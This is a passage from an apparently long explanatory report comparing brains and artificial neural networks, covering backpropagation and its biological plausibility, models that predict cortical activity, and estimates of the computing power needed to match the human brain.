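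This shows that gene activity contains information about position and that cell division could put it there efficiently, but it doesn't yet show that cells use the information. To test that, researchers would have to disturb the inherited pattern and see whether cells or axons go to the wrong places. The proposal concerns large-scale layout. An axon might find the right region by following such patterns, but would need other rules to choose among the neurons there.

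### Why a short design can be hard to find

The genome calculation is good evidence against one version of the discovery claim, which holds that engineers would have to discover an almost endless number of the brain's separate inborn mechanisms one at a time. It is much weaker evidence about how long the discoveries would take.

One reason is that the length of a description depends on the language. A cell reads the genome with machinery that folds proteins, moves molecules and divides. An engineer who wanted to run the same instructions on a computer would have to supply that machinery as well:

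length in computer code ≤ length in DNA + length of a program that imitates the cell

The last term could be very large, or the program could take far too long to run. The term probably doesn't explain intelligence, since yeast cells have much of the same machinery but no brain. An engineer who could describe the brain's learning rules directly wouldn't need to simulate protein folding. But a million lines in the genome's language might not correspond to a million lines that a programmer could write.

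Another reason is that short programs can behave in ways that are very hard to work out. Byrnes gives the example of "busy beaver" programs in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. One program with only ten instructions runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping, and mathematicians did not prove until 2024 that no other program of that size runs longer and then stops. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger makes a related argument about brains in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*. He says that growing a brain takes little information, but nobody can predict the result from that information without growing the brain. He concludes that engineers won't get close to human-like intelligence unless they use both a growth process and evolutionary selection.

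Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because people can build a system from simple learning rules without understanding what it learns, as they already do with artificial neural networks. Training also loosely resembles growth, since it turns random weights into a structure that nobody designed. Hiesinger may be right that biological growth is necessary to make a biological brain, but he doesn't show that training is an inadequate substitute for growth in building AGI.

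The remaining difficulty is finding the design. A design of 25 million bytes is one of 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of that length, so nobody could find it by guessing. Evolution found it through a process that Zador describes as operating on quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. *Complex computation from developmental priors* notes that researchers cannot yet imitate this process well enough to discover powerful network designs systematically.

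But the number of possible designs is a poor measure of how hard it is to find a good one. A network with a trillion parameters has far more possible settings than the genome has possible sequences, and training still finds settings that work, because each step calculates how to change every parameter. Natural selection provides much less guidance, because an animal's whole life affects the next generation mainly through how many offspring it leaves, and that depends on its immune system and luck as well as its brain. Evolution also didn't select for intelligence in particular, and every intermediate animal had to be able to survive. Engineers can change a whole design at once, test one ability at a time and discard the failures. They also need only one working design, and it doesn't have to be the one in the human genome.

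## Where artificial networks resemble the brain and where they do not

The artificial neural network, engineers' most successful design so far, began as a model of the brain. The two now differ in how they send signals and how they learn, which sceptics see as evidence that artificial networks lack something essential. Yet trained networks can predict activity in the parts of the brain that handle vision and language, which other researchers see as evidence that simple units capture much of what matters.

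### From the logical neuron to the trained unit

McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model neuron was either on or off. With two inputs, it computed "and" if its threshold was 2 and "or" if its threshold was 1. It could not learn, so someone had to choose every connection.

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which learned from examples. When its output was wrong, it changed each weight by

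Δwᵢ = η (target − output) xᵢ

where η is a small constant that sets the size of the step. If the unit was off when it should have been on, the weights of all its active inputs rose, which made it more likely to switch on next time. The rule worked for only one layer of adjustable weights. Later researchers replaced the on-off output with a graded one, so that a small change in a weight produced a small change in the output. This made it possible to train networks with many layers.

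According to Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, the early models left out the changing voltage of the neuron's membrane, loops between neurons, and spikes. Engineers have since added versions of all three to some networks, but they have changed the training method much less. Of the 32 combinations of network and learning rule that Al Mubasher and Awad classify, 16 use backpropagation or a close equivalent, and seven use approximations or indirect versions of it.

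### Spikes, inhibition and feedback

An artificial unit's output roughly corresponds to a neuron's firing rate. A neuron that fires 12 spikes in a fifth of a second has a rate of 60 per second, but the rate leaves out when each spike occurred. That timing can carry information and affects learning. Many synapses strengthen if the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaken if it fires just after.

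Engineers can build networks that spike, but these networks are awkward to train. A slight change in a weight usually leaves a spike unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. The usual solution is to keep the spikes when the network runs but treat them as a smooth curve when calculating the adjustments. One such network, QKFormer, correctly labels 85.65% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. Al Mubasher and Awad describe this as comparable to modest non-spiking networks of similar size. For this task, at least, spikes don't seem to add an ability that ordinary units lack.

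The brain also separates excitation from inhibition. Most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, a pattern known as Dale's law, while an artificial unit can have both positive and negative output weights. An engineer can easily remove this difference by replacing each unit with two copies that receive the same inputs, one with all the positive output weights and the other with all the negative ones. The network's output stays exactly the same. Real inhibitory neurons serve other functions, such as keeping activity stable, but Dale's law itself requires at most twice as many units.

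Feedback is a bigger difference. Brain areas send signals in both directions, whereas many image networks pass them only forwards. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and his colleagues studied pictures that monkeys recognised easily but image networks often got wrong. The monkeys' visual cortex took about 30 milliseconds longer to represent the objects in these pictures than in easier ones, which suggests that feedback was helping. But deeper networks without feedback predicted the cortex's late activity better than shallow ones. This makes sense because a loop that runs five times does the same work as five layers with identical weights. A language model also has a kind of loop, since each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

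### Learning during use

Most artificial networks stop changing their weights when training ends, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works. Training a network further can damage what it learned before, because it changes the same weights that store the earlier learning. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) list this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, among the main challenges for brain-inspired AI.

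Brains can also learn very quickly. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a mechanism that works over longer periods than the 20-millisecond window of spike timing. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and their colleagues reported an example in the mouse hippocampus, where a single long electrical event in a neuron's dendrites could make the neuron respond to a particular place from then on. Synapses that had been active within a few seconds of the event changed, even if they had not helped to cause it.

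This is the most relevant difference to AGI so far, because a system that does a job for months should get better at it. Stored notes could provide some of that improvement without changing the weights. The harder question is what determines which connections change in either kind of network.

### How backpropagation assigns blame

When a network with many layers makes a mistake, some of its weights contributed more than others. Working out which is the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it in four steps:

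1. The network processes an input and stores the activity of every unit.
2. The training program compares the output with the target to get the error.
3. The error passes backwards. Each unit receives a share of the blame from every unit it feeds, in proportion to the weight of the connection.
4. Each weight changes in proportion to the blame at its receiving end and the activity at its sending end.

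For a unit j that feeds units k, the blame and the weight change are

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ and Δwⱼᵢ = η δⱼ xᵢ

where aⱼ is the unit's total input and f′ is the slope of its function f, which measures how much a small change in that total would affect the output.

Suppose a chain has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and f leaves its input unchanged, so that f′ = 1. If the input is 1 and the two weights are 2 and 3, the hidden unit's activity is 2 and the output is 6. If the target is 5, the error is −1 and the hidden unit's blame is 3 × (−1) = −3. With η = 0.01, the first weight falls by 0.03 to 1.97, and the second by 0.02 to 2.98. The output is now about 5.87, closer to the target.

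A simpler learning rule would send the same signal, "better" or "worse", to every unit, much as a neuromodulator such as dopamine reaches many neurons at once. This can work in small networks, but in a large one each unit's effect is hard to detect among those of the others, so learning becomes very slow. Backpropagation avoids this problem by computing a separate correction for each weight.

### Why it looked impossible in a brain

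In the example, the error assigned to the hidden unit depends on the second weight, 3. In a brain, that weight would be the strength of a synapse at the far end of the neuron's axon, and there is no obvious way for that information to reach the neuron. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem, and Francis Crick raised a similar objection in 1989. Chemicals travel back along axons, but far too slowly to solve the problem. Other neurons could carry the errors back, but each of their synapses would need the same strength as the matching forward synapse, and nobody has found such exact copies in the brain.

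A brain using backpropagation would also need a separate channel for the errors. In an artificial network, errors change the weights without disturbing the activity the network uses for its task. A neuron combines its inputs, so an error signal could easily alter its firing and be passed on to other neurons as if it were information about the world. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* lists this among the main differences between backpropagation and learning in the brain. It also points out that each layer has to wait for errors from the layers ahead of it. Backpropagation must store the earlier activity in the meantime, and it requires the slope of each unit's response, which is not well defined for a spike.

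These objections are strong evidence that the brain doesn't run the algorithm exactly as engineers implement it, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't run an approximate version.

### Learning with imperfect feedback

The weight transport problem was less serious than it looked. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent errors back through fixed, random weights, a method they called feedback alignment. If the backward weight in the example above is 1 instead of 3, the hidden unit's blame is −1, the first weight falls to 1.99, and the output becomes about 5.93. The correction is smaller but still helps.

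In a larger network, let e be the list of output errors, W the forward weights and B the random backward ones. The signal from B points within 90 degrees of the one that backpropagation would send if

eᵀWBe > 0

At first, feedback sent through random weights (B) is about as likely to be wrong as right. But B affects how the network's early weights change, and those weights affect the activity that shapes the later weights (W), so W gradually comes to match B. The feedback therefore becomes useful without anything copying W. On handwritten digits, a network trained this way had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation.

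Feedback alignment does badly on harder problems. On ImageNet, it reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. Later methods let the backward weights learn too. In Kolen–Pollack learning, matching forward and backward synapses receive the same corrections, and both also shrink by a small fraction λ at each step. The corrections cancel out when one weight is subtracted from the other, leaving

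(W − Bᵀ) after a step = (1 − λ)(W − Bᵀ) before it

With λ = 0.01, 37% of the difference remains after 100 steps. The table shows results that Al Mubasher and Awad collected for ImageNet.

| Method | Accuracy | Backpropagation on the same network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Kolen–Pollack | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Product Feedback Alignment (best version) | 69.3% | 69.7% |

*Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (University of Bern, 2026) describes another way to match distant synapses, using random fluctuations in spiking to detect where forward and backward connections differ.

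Backpropagation normally trains a network with loops by going back over the whole sequence of its past activity, which a brain could hardly do. A method called e-prop instead keeps a fading trace at each synapse of recent activity in the two neurons it connects. When an error signal arrives, e-prop combines it with the trace to adjust the synapse's strength. Networks trained this way have learned to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, though not quite as well as networks trained with backpropagation.

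Some models include a separate channel for errors. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) presents one in which each area of cortex has two groups of neurons, one that represents information and one that carries errors. The connections between areas are based on measurements from the macaque visual cortex. The neurons learn continuously, without separate forward and backward phases, and the model worked across many areas. In the same team's simulations, rival models that calculate errors in dendrites failed with more than two areas.

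Even a plausible learning rule needs circuits to carry it out, and a brain has to form those circuits without an engineer. Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, reports that a team at MIT gave randomly connected units simple rules for changing their connections, and that the units organised themselves into a network that could learn, forming even the machinery that adjusts the connections.

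No rule that uses only information available at the synapse has matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or in training a large language model. This may be partly because today's chips suit the large, regular multiplications that backpropagation needs. There are now several proposed ways the brain might approximate backpropagation, but that doesn't show it uses any of them.

### Teaching signals in dendrites

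Finding error signals tailored to individual neurons would be better evidence, and dendrites are a natural place to look for them. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* explains that feedback alignment and similar models implicitly require a separate pathway for errors. A cortical neuron might not need one if it received feedback on its distant upper dendrites and ordinary input near its cell body.

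Researchers rarely know whether a given neuron should become more or less active for an animal to improve at a task. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by designing a task in which they decided what effect each neuron had. They chose eight or ten neurons in a mouse's cortex and randomly divided them into two groups. Activity in one group rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other rotated it away. The mouse got sugar water if it reached the target within 28 seconds. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that the mice learned the task within a week.

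The team recorded each neuron's activity near the cell body and further up its main dendrite. The two usually became active together, so the researchers measured whether the dendrite's response was larger or smaller than expected from the cell body's response. Dendritic responses were relatively large when the pattern was moving towards the target in the neurons that helped, and when it was moving away in the neurons that hurt. All six mice showed this reversal, which a single signal sent to every neuron would not have produced.

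The researchers then used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the upper dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice failed to learn properly. This supports the idea that the neurons learn from the signals but doesn't prove it, because the inhibition also made the neurons less active overall and could have disrupted learning in other ways. Francioni and colleagues say it remains unclear how much the signals change synapses and how much they contribute to the neurons' ongoing computation.

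The study, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the best evidence so far that the cortex gives neurons individual feedback, which is the main reason backpropagation is efficient. But the signals reflected whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas standard backpropagation uses the size of the error. The researchers also don't know whether the errors travel from one brain area to the next or arise separately in each. The brain may not need a separate error for each of a neuron's branches. *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment* (2026) examines when one signal per neuron can replace the exact errors at all its branches.

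Whether the brain approximates backpropagation matters less for AGI than for neuroscience. If it does, artificial networks already use the exact algorithm. If the brain uses something quite different, that method might explain how people learn from so few examples, but no experiment has traced that ability to how the brain assigns credit among its synapses.

### Networks that predict the visual cortex

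Researchers can also compare how the two kinds of network respond after learning. They show the same pictures to an animal and to an artificial network, then fit a weighted sum of the network's unit activities to each neuron's responses. They test the result on pictures they did not use for the fit.

A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, and no model could predict that part. Researchers therefore divide the variance the model predicts by the variance that is consistent across showings:

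share of explainable variance = variance predicted / variance that repeats

If 60% of a neuron's variance repeats and a model predicts 30%, the model's score is 50%.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and their colleagues compared an artificial network with neural recordings from monkeys that viewed 5,760 images. The network had been trained only to recognise objects, without any brain recordings. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and a middle layer explained about half in an earlier area called V4. The network had therefore developed stages somewhat like those in the brain.

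A stricter test of a network is whether researchers can use it to control neurons. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design images that should strongly excite chosen sites in V4. The images produced about 40% more activity than natural pictures did, so the network's predictions were useful even for images unlike those in the original tests.

Since then, networks have become better at vision without consistently becoming a closer match to the brain. Abdülkadir Gökce and Martin Schrimpf (2025) compared more than 600 networks and found that as networks grew and were trained on more images, their behaviour kept becoming more like people's, but their predictions of neural activity stopped improving. Drew Linsley and his colleagues (2023) found that the most accurate recent networks predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex less well than some older ones.

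### Language models and the language areas

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) tested how well 43 language models could predict brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. The best models, including the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, reached nearly 100% of the estimated limit on prediction for responses to sentences. They did much less well at predicting brain recordings from people listening to stories.

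A score near 100% means the model came close to the highest correlation the researchers thought possible, which was only about 0.32 in the main set of brain scans. Even a model that reached this limit would predict only about 10% of the variation in the raw signal (0.32² ≈ 0.10). Brain scans also average over many thousands of neurons, so a model could match them and still be wrong about individual cells.

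Ebrahim Feghhi and his colleagues (2024) found a more serious problem. Brain activity drifts slowly, so the scans for neighbouring sentences look alike whatever the sentences mean. Some studies had split sentences randomly between fitting a model and testing it, so the model could score well because of this similarity. With this kind of split, a trivial measure of how close together the sentences came predicted the scans better than language models did. Even with a fairer split, sentence length and position and the meanings of single words accounted for most of the language models' success on one widely used set of scans.

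Some evidence avoids this weakness. Ariel Goldstein and his colleagues (2025) recorded about 100 hours of everyday conversation from electrodes in the brains of four patients with epilepsy. They fitted a model to predict the recordings from the internal activity of Whisper, a speech recognition network, and it also predicted brain activity during whole conversations they had left out of the fitting. Features from the part of Whisper that processes sound best matched brain areas for hearing and speaking, while features from the part that processes language best matched higher language areas. Networks and brains therefore seem to share some real structure in language, though probably less than the scores near 100% suggested.

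### Predicting for the wrong reasons

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argued that a network can predict brain activity well without using the same information as the brain, because many features occur together in ordinary photographs. Elephants, for example, have both a characteristic shape and a characteristic skin texture, so a network that uses only texture could predict the activity of neurons that respond only to shape.

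People and artificial networks had seemed alike in how they classified ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and his colleagues separated the two features with pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always chose the cat, but a standard network usually chose the elephant. Bowers and his colleagues argue that networks fail many experiments that change one feature at a time, and that researchers should run more of them.

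DiCarlo and several colleagues replied that such experiments belong in the same set of tests as the brain recordings, and that critics had no better model that could take in any image and predict a response. Tal Golan and his colleagues argued that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so if one network fails, that refutes only that version. Later work gives this some support. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a much larger vision network chose shape over texture in 87% of cases.

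The replies defend the research programme better than they defend any conclusion drawn from a high score. If one network's failure doesn't count against the others, one network's success can't show much about networks in general either. Colin Conwell and his colleagues (2024) compared 224 vision models and found that very different designs often predicted activity in the human visual cortex about equally well. These designs can't all work as the brain does, so the scores are too coarse to identify the right mechanism. Using a network to design images that excite particular neurons is a better test, because it tests the network on unusual combinations of features.

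### How few biological details a model needs

Models that explain what single neurons do provide a different kind of evidence. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that being a brain strongly affects which methods the brain uses, but that surprisingly few biological details are responsible. They distinguish details that constrain a method from details that only help carry it out. For example, the chemical treatment of silicon is vital to a computer chip but doesn't determine which programs the chip can run, whereas a limit on memory does.

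Their examples include models of how dopamine neurons signal unexpected rewards, how the cerebellum learns, and how animals keep track of the direction they face. These models use simple units and weights, with no glia, dendrites or timing of individual spikes. In the model of direction, neurons form a ring, and a bump of activity moves around it as the animal turns. Artificial networks trained to track position by adding up movements develop the same kind of mechanism that researchers have found in flies and mammals. This similarity is more convincing than a high prediction score, because researchers understand the mechanism in both the networks and the animals.

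Two details do a lot of the work in Whittington and Dorrell's account: firing rates can't be negative, and activity uses energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, u and v, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. One option is to give each neuron its own quantity, with a constant added to keep the rate from going below zero:

u + 1 and v + 1

Another is to mix them:

(u + v)/√2 + √2 and (u − v)/√2 + √2

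Both pairs carry the same information. If energy use is the average of the squared rates, the separate code uses 8/3 and the mixed code uses 14/3, or 75% more. If negative rates were allowed, neither code would need the added constants and both would use 2/3. The need to save energy and the ban on negative rates therefore together favour neurons that each represent one thing, which are common in the brain. The result depends on the task, because a mixed code can be better when the quantities tend to vary together.

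Whittington and Dorrell guess that ion channels, spikes, dendrites, glia and the details of synaptic learning play a lesser role in most of the cases researchers understand. They admit there are exceptions, that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", and that it rests mostly on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. Vision is harder because nobody knows what method the brain uses there. They also chose cases where simple models had already succeeded, which may make such models look better than they are. They set aside the question of how synapses learn, where the sceptic's case is strongest.

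Their argument is about explaining brains, but it is also relevant to the mechanism claim, because a machine can leave out any detail that only serves the method.

### From likeness to ability

Differences between artificial networks and brains don't show that networks lack an ability, because different mechanisms can produce the same ability. For example, spiking and non-spiking networks can both recognise photographs, and extra layers can replace some feedback. Differences are useful to sceptics mainly as clues about which abilities networks might lack. Of the differences discussed here, learning during use is the most promising clue, because it is already a known weakness of artificial networks.

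A model can resemble the brain's language areas without reasoning well, because people reason and plan largely with other parts of the brain. GPT-2 came close to the estimated limit for predicting brain responses to sentences, but in 2019 it often wrote incoherent stories and couldn't reliably do simple arithmetic. Badr AlKhamissi and his colleagues (2025) followed eight language models through training and found that their match with the language areas rose early, as they learned grammar, and then levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning kept improving.

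Similarity between a network and a brain area can show that simple units are enough for some of what the area does. When a network of such units recognises objects and also goes through stages similar to those in the visual cortex, it becomes harder to argue that vision depends on dendrites or astrocytes. But in 2014 about half of the explainable variance in the monkeys' neurons was still unexplained, and only tests of ability, not these scores, can show whether that half matters to what the animal can do.

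## How much computing power would match the brain

Ordinary artificial units can imitate a neuron with dendrites, and a single slowly changing number can do some of what an astrocyte does. But imitating billions of cells might take more computing power than any machine has. Whether the brain is too large to match therefore depends on how many operations per second are needed to do what it does, as well as on how many synapses it has. Estimates of the operations needed differ by many powers of ten, mainly because researchers disagree about how much of the biology a machine would have to include.

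### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough estimate is in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software.

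That is different from asking for the smallest number that would do. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a cleverer design could need far fewer. He used four methods:

1. The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.
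2. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scales up.
3. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a maximum.
4. The communication method compares how much information moves around inside brains and computers.

Carlsmith relied mainly on the mechanistic method, which gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He concluded that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

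The other methods give a rough check. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter summary, describes two estimates based on the retina, the layer at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Estimates based on artificial networks that predict the retina's output more fully range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight because the networks may use far more operations than necessary.

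The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

This also limits the FLOP/s required if a computer needs no more than about one operation for each bit the brain erases. Carlsmith thinks the limit probably holds but doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

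AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses the communication method, which starts by estimating how many signals cross the brain's connections each second. It then assumes that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as supercomputers, which gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but nobody knows whether the ratios are similar.

### Synapses, spikes and operations

The central calculation in the mechanistic method is

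FLOP/s = synapses × average spikes per second × operations per signal

Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals arrive at synapses each second. In the simplest model, each signal adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per signal to cover details such as the gradual rise and fall of the current. The lowest values give 10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷. Middle values, such as 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 operations per signal, give about 10¹⁵.

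Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire 10 or even 100 times a second. The brain probably doesn't have enough energy for this. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that firing an average of 1.8 times a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and firing 13 times a second would use more than the whole body.

Of the three inputs, the number of operations per signal affects the estimate most, because it varies a hundredfold while the other two vary tenfold each. Carlsmith also assumes that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving, and this assumption, which is outside the formula, matters even more. A program that updated every synapse 1,000 times a second would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, at least 1,000 times as many as one that updated synapses only when spikes arrived.

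Learning is another large uncertainty. Carlsmith's best guess is that it also takes 1 to 100 operations per signal, which leaves his range unchanged. One reason is that many of the brain's lasting changes are slow. In adult mice, only 3–5% of the small bulges that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Another reason is that training an artificial network with backpropagation takes only about twice as much computation per step as running it. The brain's own learning rule could take much more, but Carlsmith sees no strong reason to assume so just because nobody knows what the rule is.

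### How the cost rises with detail

A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. The computing power this takes depends on how closely the model follows the biology. The table combines Carlsmith's estimates with three that Sandberg and Bostrom made in 2008 for emulating a brain.

| What the model includes | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| A simple artificial unit for each neuron, updated 100 times a second | 10¹³ |
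| Two equations per neuron, which reproduce many patterns of spiking | 10¹⁵ |
| Equations for the main membrane channels, with each neuron treated as a single point | 10¹⁷ |
| A spiking network (2008) | 10¹⁸ |
| A deep artificial network for each neuron | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Electrophysiology, meaning detailed electrical activity throughout each cell (2008) | 10²² |
| Metabolism, meaning the chemistry inside cells as well (2008) | 10²⁵ |

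Carlsmith thinks that equations for membrane channels are more than a machine would need to match the brain's abilities. He also points out that Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ operations a second for a spiking network doesn't follow from their own method, because multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second gives 10¹⁹.

The figure for deep networks comes from the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and his colleagues trained to imitate a cortical neuron. The network performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith called this an interesting sign that matching the brain might require very high computing power, but not strong evidence, partly because a smaller network might do the same job.

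The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron later did so with a few thousand parameters. If it has 5,000 parameters, each used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, it needs 10⁷ FLOP/s. A brain made of such neurons would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 2,000 times less than the original estimate. Even this is probably too high, because most of the brain's neurons are granule cells, which have few synapses and should be much easier to imitate.

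Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a more general reason why dendrites may add little computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one operation each, then applies a function that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among 10 branches, each of which applies its own function to 100 of them, the branches use 1,100 operations and the cell body uses another 20 to combine the results, or 1,120 in all. The neuron can now compute more interesting things with only 11% more operations. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron can't have more branches than inputs, so the increase could never exceed about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if the program computes at a synapse only when a spike arrives but has to update every branch all the time. Branches could then raise the total a hundredfold or more.

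The highest figures in the table are for emulation and are not estimates of what AGI needs. Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s, but nobody has shown that intelligence depends on such detail.

### What glia and slow chemicals add

Carlsmith accepted that glia probably take part in the brain's information processing, but gave several reasons to think they add little to the computing power needed to match it. There are about as many glia as neurons, so if each took as much computing power to model as a neuron, the total would only double. Many of their signals take seconds. One study he cites also estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which would be strange if glia did most of the computing.

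He made a similar case about neuropeptides, which often affect whole groups of cells at once and act through slow receptors. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet. A program could therefore update neuropeptides far less often than synapses, and use one number for many cells.

Before the recent work on astrocytes, Carlsmith called the evidence that glia matter to behaviour only moderate. The 2025 studies of zebrafish and mice make that evidence much stronger. But they also support his point about speed, because the signals they describe take seconds or tens of seconds. The sequences of astrocyte activity that researchers found in mice in 2026 are similarly slow.

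By a rough calculation, simulating such signals might take little computing power. If astrocytes are 20–40% of glia, as Carlsmith reports, the brain has at most about 34 billion of them. Giving each one a leaky counter, with two operations per update and ten updates a second, would take about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range. Norepinephrine also controls which other transmitters an astrocyte responds to, and modeling this would add a few more slowly changing numbers per cell.

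The computing power needed could be much higher if an astrocyte's fine branches work separately. A counter at every synapse would take 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range but above his central estimate. In the memory model by Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, every pair of branches has its own link, though no experiment has found such links. If 20 billion astrocytes shared 10¹⁴ synapses, each astrocyte would have 5,000 branches and about 12.5 million pairs, for a total of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ links. Updating each link just once a second would exceed the top of Carlsmith's range.

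The long-range astrocyte networks described in April 2026 are also missing from Carlsmith's estimate, but nobody has shown that they carry fast signals that a program would have to calculate. The recent findings therefore weaken the case for ignoring glia, though they don't undermine the view that modelling them would take fairly little computing power.

### One chip and a data centre

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022 and still in wide use, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI, which equals Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast. About 100 H100s would reach the top of Carlsmith's range, and two million could run a deep network for every neuron.

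The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If it does as much arithmetic per watt as an H100, it performs about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That would be enough for more than a million brains if each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only about two-thirds of what one brain would need if every neuron were modelled as a deep network. A model that included metabolism would need about 7,000 such data centres.

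Computing power alone is therefore unlikely to be a barrier, unless AGI requires simulating the brain's biology in great detail. A single H100 still can't do everything a person can, because speed is useless without the right program, as Carlsmith repeatedly warned. Training also takes much more computation than running the trained network. One image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

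### Why moving data is harder than arithmetic

FLOP/s don't measure how much data a computer can store or how fast it can move that data. Even at one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses need 100 terabytes of memory. One H100 might be able to do the arithmetic, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the synaptic strengths would take 1,250 of them. The chips would also have to exchange signals constantly.

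The speed at which chips do arithmetic has grown much faster than the speed at which they move data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has improved about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for the speed of reading memory and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. Over 20 years, these rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Engineers call the growing gap the "memory wall".

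Moving data slows brain models more than most programs. A neuron's spike affects thousands of others, whose data may be scattered across many chips, and each synapse needs only a little arithmetic once its data arrives. Language models use memory more efficiently because a chip can read a weight once and apply it to many words, or to many users' requests, before reading the next one.

*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) describes how Wenlian Lu and his colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses on more than 14,000 graphics chips. Communication between the chips was the critical problem. Lu's team divided the chips into groups, let those within a group exchange data directly, and sent messages between groups through a single machine in each. They also overlapped sending, computing and receiving so that chips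 spent less time waiting.

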